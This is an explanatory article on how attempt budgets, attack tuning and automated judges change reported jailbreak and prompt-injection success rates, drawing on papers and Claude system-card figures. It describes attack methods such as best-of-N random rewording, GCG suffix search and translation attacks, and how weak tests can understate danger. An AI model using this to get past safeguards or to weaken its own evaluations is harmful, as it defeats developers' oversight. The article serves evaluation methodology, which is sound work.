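# Researcher degrees of freedom in setting attack strength for AI safety evaluations

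## What is chosen when a safety test sets the strength of its attacks?

Safety tests of AI systems usually measure how often attackers got past a system's safeguards, or how well the system did on a dangerous task. Attack strength is how hard the testers tried to make the system fail. It includes the number of attempts they made, the computing power, time and skill they used, the access they had, and whether they adapted their methods to the system. Almost none of these has an agreed setting. Psychologists call such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" because the people running a study can choose among several defensible options, and their choice can change the result.

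Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of complying each time it receives a harmful request. Two teams test it, honestly and without error, on the same 100 harmful requests. The first team sends each request once, gets one harmful answer, reports a success rate of 1% and calls the model safe. The second team sends each request 100 times and counts it as a success for the attacker if any of the answers is harmful. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, for each request, so this team reports a success rate of 63% and calls the model unsafe.

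In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in plain wording to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model. A language model then scored the answers. It rated none harmful when Llama gave one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request, it rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

### The tests and their terms

Red teaming is the general name for this work. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

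The attacks come in a few types. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) reads them and follows them instead of the user's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails among the possible results. NIST calls this kind of prompt injection "indirect" and also recognises a direct kind, where the attacker types the hostile text. Attackers who are able to fine-tune the model can continue its training on their own examples until it stops refusing.

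Someone or something then has to decide whether a given response counts as a successful attack. This is the judge. It may be a person, a simple rule that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model. From the judge's verdicts the testers compute the attack success rate, or ASR. For *n* harmful goals, with up to *K* attempts at each:

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}}{n}$$

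As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the attacker achieves, although its name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. In the invented example, the second team sent 10,000 messages and got about 100 harmful answers, so 1% of its messages worked, the same share as for the first team. Those answers happened to cover about 63 different requests, and the ASR is calculated from that number.

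Other safety tests measure what a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network. A model may not show its full ability when first asked, so testers try to bring it out through better prompts, more computing time per task, fine-tuning, or a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act in steps. This work is called elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a calculator app that improves a model's mathematics. Elicitation effort plays the same part in these tests as attack effort does in a jailbreak test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one developer promises to use the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if it plans to release the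 model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Even then, the developer treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Researcher degrees of freedom in psychology

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). They ran an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or to a control song. According to the analysis, the students who heard The Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own birth dates, than those who heard the control song, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the statistical methods were legitimate, but the freedom to choose among those methods produced an absurd result.

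To measure how much such freedom matters, they simulated 15,000 samples of data that contained no effect at all. A researcher who makes no choices along the way should find a "significant" effect in 5% of such samples. The other rates were much higher:

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
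| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Take gender into account or leave it out | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions or keep it | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Choosing when to stop collecting data can produce false positives by itself. If there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, checks for significance after each further one and gives up at 50 will still find a significant result 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues argued that researchers make such choices without malice, because they want a significant result, often can't tell which choice is best, and easily persuade themselves that the convenient one is right.

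Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further and argued that a single analysis is enough to cause the problem. A researcher looks at the data, picks an analysis that makes sense for them and runs it once. If the data had been different, another analysis would have made just as much sense. In their notation, a test with a fixed plan is *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the details of the analysis. Researchers mostly compute *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where those details depend on the data. Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" (trying analyses until one gives a low enough p-value), because researchers who know they did no such thing conclude that their work doesn't have the problem.

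*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about AI research. It lists the researcher's choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, number of retries, method of reading the answers and measure of success, and notes that these options multiply into many combinations. Many of the choices are easy to vary and have no principled default.

### The choices that set attack strength

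A team that designs a safety test has to settle most of the following, whether it thinks about them or not:

- how many attempts the attacker gets at each harmful goal
- how many turns a conversation may run before it counts as a failed attempt
- how much computing power an automated attack may spend on improving its prompts
- which attack to use, and how carefully to tune it
- what the attacker knows about the defence, and whether the attack may adapt to it (an adaptive attack) or stays as it was before the test (a static attack)
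- how many hours human testers get, and how skilled they are
- the token budget, meaning how much text the model may process or produce on one task
- which tools and scaffold the model has
- whether the testers may fine-tune the model
- when to stop

The number of attempts allowed per goal can differ more than a hundredfold between attacks, even within one study. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of safety training, tried four attacks on each model. Two of them got 3 attempts per goal, while a collection of human jailbreaks got 339. Each attack had the same budget for every model, so the study's comparison of models under one attack is fair, but the paper warns readers against comparing the success rates of different attacks.

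Studies that use the same attack can run it at different strengths. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original version takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a string of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 250 steps. They also ran PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to get past another, with three parallel lines of rewriting, where the safety-training study had used 20. They chose these settings to suit the models and computing resources they had. Many other attack budgets probably also depend on the resources a laboratory has at the time.

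Ten choices with only two reasonable settings each would allow 1,024 different tests of the same system, and the reader normally sees one. A threat model narrows the choices by stating who the attacker is and what goals, access and resources they have. If the attacker is a bored teenager with a free account, for example, the test should exclude fine-tuning and allow a few dozen attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that tests with different attempt budgets address different attackers, so their results should not be compared as if they measured the same thing. Readers often cannot tell what a study measured. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreak literature and found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation.

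### Who gains from which choice

Researchers who publish a new defence look better if the attacks on it are weak. Nasr and colleagues argue that a robust defence can appear "deceptively easy" to build when it is tested against fixed attacks or attackers with little computing power. They report that researchers commonly reuse old collections of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. Another common habit is to run an off-the-shelf automated attack on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. There are innocent reasons for both, since automated attacks on language models are slow, expensive and hard to tune, and skilled human testers cost a lot. But the cheaper test also makes the defence look stronger, and a researcher with a deadline can choose it without meaning to mislead anyone.

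Researchers who publish a new attack have the opposite interest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one case, in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request for their own attack (8 under each of 49 sampling settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, but they drew only one response per request for GCG. GCG ran 500 steps of search before that response, so it is not obvious which attack had the larger budget overall. But because GCG had only one chance to succeed on each request, the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 tells us little about which method is better.

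Developers who test their own models before release benefit when the measured danger is low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) claims that companies design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Both works use these points to argue for outside scrutiny, but a conflict of interest does not prove that any particular test was weak. Some developers commit to strong elicitation, as in the framework quoted above, but a phrase like "best presently-available scaffolds" leaves much to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

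### Where the comparison with p-hacking fails

For most security questions, a team that tries hundreds of attacks and reports the one that worked is not p-hacking. If a psychologist runs 20 independent analyses on data with no effect in them, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^20, about 64%. The same formula gave almost the same figure for the second team in the invented example. But any significant result the psychologist finds is an error, whereas the second team's log contains actual harmful answers that a criminal could also have got in an afternoon.

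A claim that a system is secure concerns the worst case. It means that attackers of a certain strength cannot break the system, so one working attack refutes it, however many attacks failed before. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", which needs no success rate. Nasr and colleagues hold that the attacker who matters is the strongest possible one, who adapts to the defence and whose computing budget the testers do not restrict artificially. On this view, a competent tester tries many attacks.

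Stopping early is the choice to be suspicious of. People testing their own defence are tempted to stop while no attack has succeeded, whereas a psychologist under the sway of wishful thinking stops once something turns up. Gelman and Loken's argument applies here almost unchanged. Suppose a team runs a modest attack on its new defence, sees a success rate of 0% and writes the paper. Had the rate been 40%, the team would have repaired the defence and tested again. Although the team ran only one test and did not search for a favourable result, its 0% depends on a decision it made after seeing the result. A 0% success rate is weak evidence even without this problem, because red teams can overlook weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming empirically effective but lists among its problems that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

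Researchers are free to keep trying attacks only when the question is whether a system can be broken. Once they claim that one attack beats another, or that one model is safer than another, unequal effort misleads just as it does in psychology. The successes also have to be real. A judge that sometimes labels a harmless answer harmful will, given enough answers, report a break where there was none, so extra attempts then produce false positives of the kind that Simmons and colleagues simulated. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

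As their first remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers decide before collecting any data when they will stop, and report that rule. They considered the choice of rule secondary, but it matters more in a security test, because a team could commit in advance to one attempt per request, follow that rule, and still test almost nothing.

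## How does the number of attempts change the reported success rate?

A language model chooses each word of its answer partly at random, so it can refuse a request four times and comply the fifth time. Giving an attacker more attempts can raise the attack success rate (ASR) but can't lower it. How fast the rate rises is harder to predict, because some requests succeed almost immediately and others only after thousands of attempts.

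### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a certain request succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no influence on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

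If *p* is 0.1%, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of success in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99% in 5,000. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off. For any small *p*, an attacker who makes 1/*p* attempts has about a 63% chance of success. If a developer makes a model one-tenth as likely to comply, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This seriously hinders someone typing by hand but is only a minor obstacle if the attacker uses a script.

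The expected value of ASR@K is the average of this probability over all the requests in the test. Not every paper uses the symbol this way, though. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses ASR@4 for the share of requests that drew an answer with a harm score of at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, so the 4 is a score threshold rather than a number of attempts.

### Why one average probability misleads

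Using the success rate from a test with one attempt per request as *p* in the formula usually gives the wrong rate for 100 attempts, because *p* differs between requests. For example, in an invented set of 100 requests, the model never complies with 50, complies 1% of the time with each of another 30, and complies 10% of the time with each of the remaining 20.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
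|---|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 50 requests with *p* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes among the 30 requests with *p* = 0.01 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Successes among the 20 requests with *p* = 0.1 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| **Expected ASR** | **2.3%** | **15.9%** | **39.0%** |
| ASR predicted from the average *p* of 0.023 | 2.3% | 20.8% | 90.2% |

By the hundredth attempt, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on all 20 easy requests. Half of the requests never succeed, so the true success rate levels off at 50%, while the rate calculated from the average *p* approaches 100%.

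The error is always an overestimate. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* is concave in *p*, so the average of its values is never higher than its value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality). The formula with the average *p* therefore gives an upper bound for ASR@K, which the true rate reaches only if all requests are equally easy. The rate at one attempt is a lower bound. In the invented example, a reader who knew only the 2.3% could conclude only that the rate at 100 attempts is between 2.3% and 90.2%.

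### When two success rates can be compared

To explain what goes wrong when researchers compare success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between an estimand, which is the quantity researchers want to learn, and an estimate, which is the number they get from their data. The reported ASR is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from some population of harmful goals. That probability, the estimand, depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. A threat model should specify all three. The estimand also depends on how the researchers combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

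Two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if the rates measure those quantities accurately. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another can violate the second condition. They illustrate a failure of the first with a medical example, in which researchers compare three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. More patients and narrower confidence intervals wouldn't fix this comparison, because the two rates would still measure survival over different periods.

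They find the same fault in the comparison between Generation Exploitation, with its reported ASR of 0.89, and GCG, with 0.31. In simplified notation, where *R* is a response and *J*(*R*) = 1 means that the judge counts it as a success, the two estimands are:

$$\alpha_{\text{GCG}} = P\big[J(R) = 1\big] \qquad \alpha_{\text{GE}} = P\big[\max\big(J(R_1), \dots, J(R_{392})\big) = 1\big]$$

The left-hand success rate is the chance that a single response is harmful, and the right-hand rate is the chance that at least one of 392 is. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 versions of the attack text that GCG produces during its search, and count a success if any works.

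Huang and colleagues, who proposed Generation Exploitation, argued that certain sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. One of these settings is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this claim on two sizes of Llama 2 with the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. With one response per request, the ASR stayed around 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature.

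The average success rate can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate rises because the successes spread out over more requests. A model that always complies with 20 out of 100 requests and never with the rest has an ASR of 20% at one attempt, and so does a model that complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. At 49 attempts, the first model's ASR is still 20%, while the second's is close to 100%. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first pattern to the second. Its chance of complying fell for many requests, but for a larger number it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

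A complicated attack that gets many attempts may succeed mostly because of the repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving the jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts as well, on Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, and got an attack success rate of 0.83. In Chu and colleagues' published results, the best jailbreak reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6.

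The two figures come from different judges, so the gap of 0.05 may not be exact. The requests were also mild. Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 complied with 31% of them at the first attempt, and one request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. This makes 0.83 a poor guide to how often the model would help with something dangerous, but the published jailbreaks were tested on the same easy requests. Llama 2 is an old model, and an attacker who can't raise the temperature would gain less from repetition. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues have a good case for recommending that anyone who reports the best of *K* attempts for a new jailbreak should show that it beats *K* plain repetitions.

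Readers can rarely correct such comparisons. A table that gives only the success rate for the best of 50 attempts doesn't include the rate for one attempt, and researchers can compute that later only if they stored every response with its verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### Predicting the result of many attempts from a few

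Even in a fair comparison, where two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one succeeds more often can depend on that number. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One, ADV-LLM, uses a model trained to write text that gets a request past the safeguards. The other randomly changes letters and capitalization in the request. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt per request, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

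The random changes come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Hughes and colleagues published in 2024. Their attack makes a new random variation of the request for each attempt and stops when one works. They found that the success rate followed a regular curve as the number of attempts grew:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}K) \approx a K^{-b}$$

After fitting *a* and *b* to a modest number of attempts, they could extend the curve to a larger number. But the formula only described the data, and *b*, which could not be known beforehand, varied a lot between combinations of attack, model and judge.

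Feng and colleagues offer an explanation. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Each attempt is then a Bernoulli trial (a weighted coin toss) with the probability that belongs to its request. To get the share of requests that survive *K* attempts, they average (1 − *p*)^*K* over the Beta distribution, which gives an exact formula and, for large *K*, a simple approximation:

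$$1 - \text{ASR@}K = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, K^{-\alpha}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Because *p* varies across requests, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to *K*^−α, much more slowly than the exponential decline that would occur if every request had the same *p*. The requests that survive *K* attempts are mostly those with a *p* below about 1/*K*, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests is proportional to *K*^−α when *K* is large. The formula also explains the curve of Hughes and colleagues, since −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR when the ASR is close to 1, and their *b* then equals α.

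In practice, the testers make a small number of attempts, *m*, at every request and count the successes for each. From these counts they estimate α by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. They then start from the rate they measured at *m* attempts and extend it:

$$\text{ASR@}K \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

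Suppose that 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and that α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts tenfold multiplies the 40% that have not succeeded by 10^−0.4, or about 0.4, which leaves 16%. The predicted ASR at 1,000 attempts is therefore 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000, then made the 1,000 attempts to check. Over the 12 combinations, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 at worst. A simpler method, which estimates *p* separately for each request and puts it into the formula for repeated attempts, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its error was larger because it estimates *p* as zero for any request with no success in 100 attempts,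 and a request with a *p* of 0.1% has a 90% chance of that result.

The same equation, turned around, gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate τ:

$$K_\tau \approx m\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}m}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This could be a more useful measure of safety than a success rate, since it tells a developer roughly what an attack would cost. For a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 attempts per request that three combinations would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223, so the largest error was 19%. The estimate gets shakier when α is small and the target is far away. If the ASR is 80% at 200 attempts, an α of 0.4 puts the 95% mark at 6,400 attempts and an α of 0.3 puts it at about 20,000. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means fast growth, but their equations give the opposite.)

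The model is weakest on requests that never succeed, because a Beta distribution gives no probability to a *p* of exactly zero. Its predicted ASR therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase. For the invented set of 100 requests, a Beta curve that matches the rates at one attempt and at 100 attempts predicts about 60% at 1,000 attempts and 74% at 10,000, while the true rate levels off at 50%. Feng and colleagues propose adding a parameter for the share of unbreakable requests, but they don't test this on real models. It would also be hard to fit, because 100 failures in a row are almost as likely when *p* is one in ten thousand as when it is zero.

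The evidence also comes from models that broke easily. In all 12 combinations the true ASR at 1,000 attempts was above 72%, and in six it was above 95%. The method may not work as well on a model whose rate is still 2% after many attempts, which is where a developer would most like to use it. The fitted parameters apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so changing any of these requires a new fit. The method also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the curve predicts, and one whose account the provider closes after 50 suspicious messages would do worse.

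### What developers report for current models

Anthropic has published prompt-injection results at several attempt counts for some of its Claude models. Where the source separates rates with and without additional safeguards, the table gives the rates without them.

| Model | Test | 1 attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
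| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a computer's graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark, built with Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for Opus 4.5 that flatten in the same way as the invented example. The formula with an average *p* of 4.7% predicts 38% at 10 attempts, fairly close to the reported 33.6%, but it predicts 99% at 100 attempts, where the reported rate was 63%. The Beta model fits better, though not exactly. A curve through the rates at 1 and 100 attempts gives about 27% at 10.

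VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 (the report its developer published with the model). At 200 attempts, the attack success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without those safeguards. Someone quoting a single success rate from this system card could therefore report one as low as 0% or as high as 78.6%, depending on which test they chose.

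TechFeed gives Opus 5's success rates at one and at 15 attempts. They come from a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score, and the change makes long-term progress hard to track. The figures of 63% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 should not be read as a thirtyfold improvement, because the first is for 100 attempts on one test and the second is for 15 attempts on another.

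The success rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are comparable because they come from the same test with the same number of attempts. The difference is much easier to see at 15 attempts, where the rate falls from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, than at one attempt, where the two models are 0.3 points apart. For Opus 5 at 100 attempts, the floor and ceiling described earlier give a rough range of 2.0% to about 13%, if attempts are independent.

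Anthropic's newer models seem to be no worse. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (2026), from late September. A few weeks earlier, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model to date on the newer benchmark.

When the Opus 4.6 card came out, VentureBeat found no other developer that published prompt-injection rates by number of attempts. Gray Swan's benchmark fills part of the gap, and The Decoder cites rates on it as high as 92% for competing models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated attacker the company trained, reports that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so their scores had almost no room to improve. This claim is hard to interpret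 without the number of attempts, because a test that is saturated at one attempt can still separate models at 100.

Some evaluations allow many attempts at each goal but report the success rate per attempt. Anthropic tested its browser agent by giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, and reported that 1.4% of all attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This figure doesn't show in what share of environments the attacker succeeded at least once. That share would be 1.4% if every attempt worked in some environments and none worked in the rest. It would be about 76% if each attempt in every environment had an independent 1.4% chance of success.

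The results of a large public competition have the same ambiguity. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two government bodies, describe a contest in which participants tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan reported that no model was immune and calculated each model's attack success rate from all attempts, which totaled more than 272,000. This rate depends on who took part and how they spent their attempts, so a hundred failures by a beginner lower it without making the model safer.

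Even the success rate for a single attempt can differ widely between tests of the same model. On the newer benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. In a coding environment, VentureBeat reported, an attacker that adapted its attacks to the model succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards, about 14 times the benchmark rate, and in 2.09% with safeguards. The environments differ as well as the attackers, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

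## Does a longer search find real failures or scoring errors?

A search that makes many attempts keeps any answer the judge labels harmful, so it collects the judge's mistakes along with the model's failures. Suppose a model never complies with harmful requests, but the judge wrongly labels 1% of its harmless answers as harmful. With 100 attempts per request and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The testers would report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 63% for a model that never complied. If the judge made no mistakes, a model that complied on 1% of attempts would have the same ASR, so the ASR alone can't distinguish the two models.

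Most tests contain both real successes and false ones. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is harmful, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For *K* independent attempts at one request:

$$P(\text{request counts as broken}) = 1 - \big(1 - [\,pt + (1-p)f\,]\big)^K$$

If the model complies once in 1,000 answers, *t* is 80% and *f* is 1%, then about 93% of the flagged answers are harmless. More attempts don't lower this share, because real and false successes both grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Missed harmful answers matter less in a long search. If a request draws five harmful answers, a judge that misses 20% of harmful answers will miss all five only 0.03% of the time, whereas a single false label is enough to count the request as broken. Keeping the best of many attempts therefore tends to raise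 the reported rate.

Scoring errors make up a larger share of reported failures as models get safer. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers supplied with most such tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. At those rates, 14% of flags are correct if 5% of answers are harmful, but only 3% are correct if 1% are harmful.

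### How far apart judges can be

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which used a written rubric to score whether the answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

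Translation attacks, which send the request in a less widely used language and translate the answer back, had an ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. They ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read the 50 answers selected for Vicuna and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone commit a crime. The rubric was less strict than the classifier on an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, which had an ASR of 37.3% under the rubric and 0% under the classifier.

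The plain-repetition test also used the rubric, and Llama 2's ASR rose from 0% with one answer per request to 50% with 100. The other two methods agreed on 0% for one answer, but with 100 answers the classifier gave 80% and keyword matching gave 100%, 50 points above the rubric. A manual review put the rate at about 42%, so repetition did uncover real failures, but more than half of the keyword successes were probably false. The review was informal and relied on one author's sense of what counts as success.

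These figures come from only 50 requests and from small models, two of them old. Nguyen and colleagues ran no significance tests and did not repeat the full experiment. Nobody had checked the rubric-based judge, Qwen3-30B, against human labels in this setting, and the same model helped run two of the attacks. One of those attacks, which rephrases requests persuasively, had the highest average rubric score.

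The study's experiment on attack budgets is harder to interpret. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request at first beat the science-fiction attack by 64% to 32%. The researchers then gave the science-fiction attack five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. After these changes, the science-fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. But cutting the parallel searches reduced both the number of answers and the number of starting points for the rewriting attack, so the reversal doesn't show how much the number of attempts matters.

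### What people found when they read the answers

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) ran a much longer search, sending 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small open model. One judge, Granite Guardian, flagged at least one answer to every request, for an ASR of 100%. When a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, also had to flag the same answer, 39 requests had no successful attack and the ASR was about 90%.

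He then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting for how often each combination of verdicts occurred, he estimated that 14% of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 answers flagged by Granite alone were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, or roughly 140 false successes per request in a search of this length. On the other requests it wrongly flagged nearly 4% of the answers, but some of its flags there were correct.

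The judges also missed harmful answers, including 3 in a sample of 96 that both had passed as harmless. At that rate, they may have missed about 120,000 harmful answers among the 3.8 million that both passed, four times as many as they caught. The sample is small, so the true share of harmful answers in that group could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Most of the 400 requests may therefore really have been broken, although most of Granite's evidence for this was wrong.

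Judge errors can also change which attack looks best. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on 1,437 (22%). In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR generated up to 10,000 random variations of each request. That attack came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flags that were correct.

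The title refers to the finding that four other judges did little better than chance on these answers. They probably do better in general, because the set included only answers that had already received a positive verdict, not plain refusals, which are easy to score. But a long search also selects answers with positive verdicts, so the result is relevant to anyone who reports the best of many attempts.

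*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, about 45% of which people labelled harmful. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that people agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
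| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short rubric | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short rubric | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short rubric | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The verdicts of the three general-purpose models were also easy to change. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer that a model had correctly flagged, the model changed its verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. The audit used small open judges, a single set of answers, and rubrics that Gao had not tuned, so stronger judges might do better.

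Both studies used the HarmBench classifier, but its error rates were very different. Gao's figures imply that it flagged about 16% of harmless answers. In Biroli's search, it flagged only 0.3% of all answers, harmful or not. Testers therefore can't apply a judge's false-positive rate from an earlier paper to their own attack.

### The proposal to count only consistent successes

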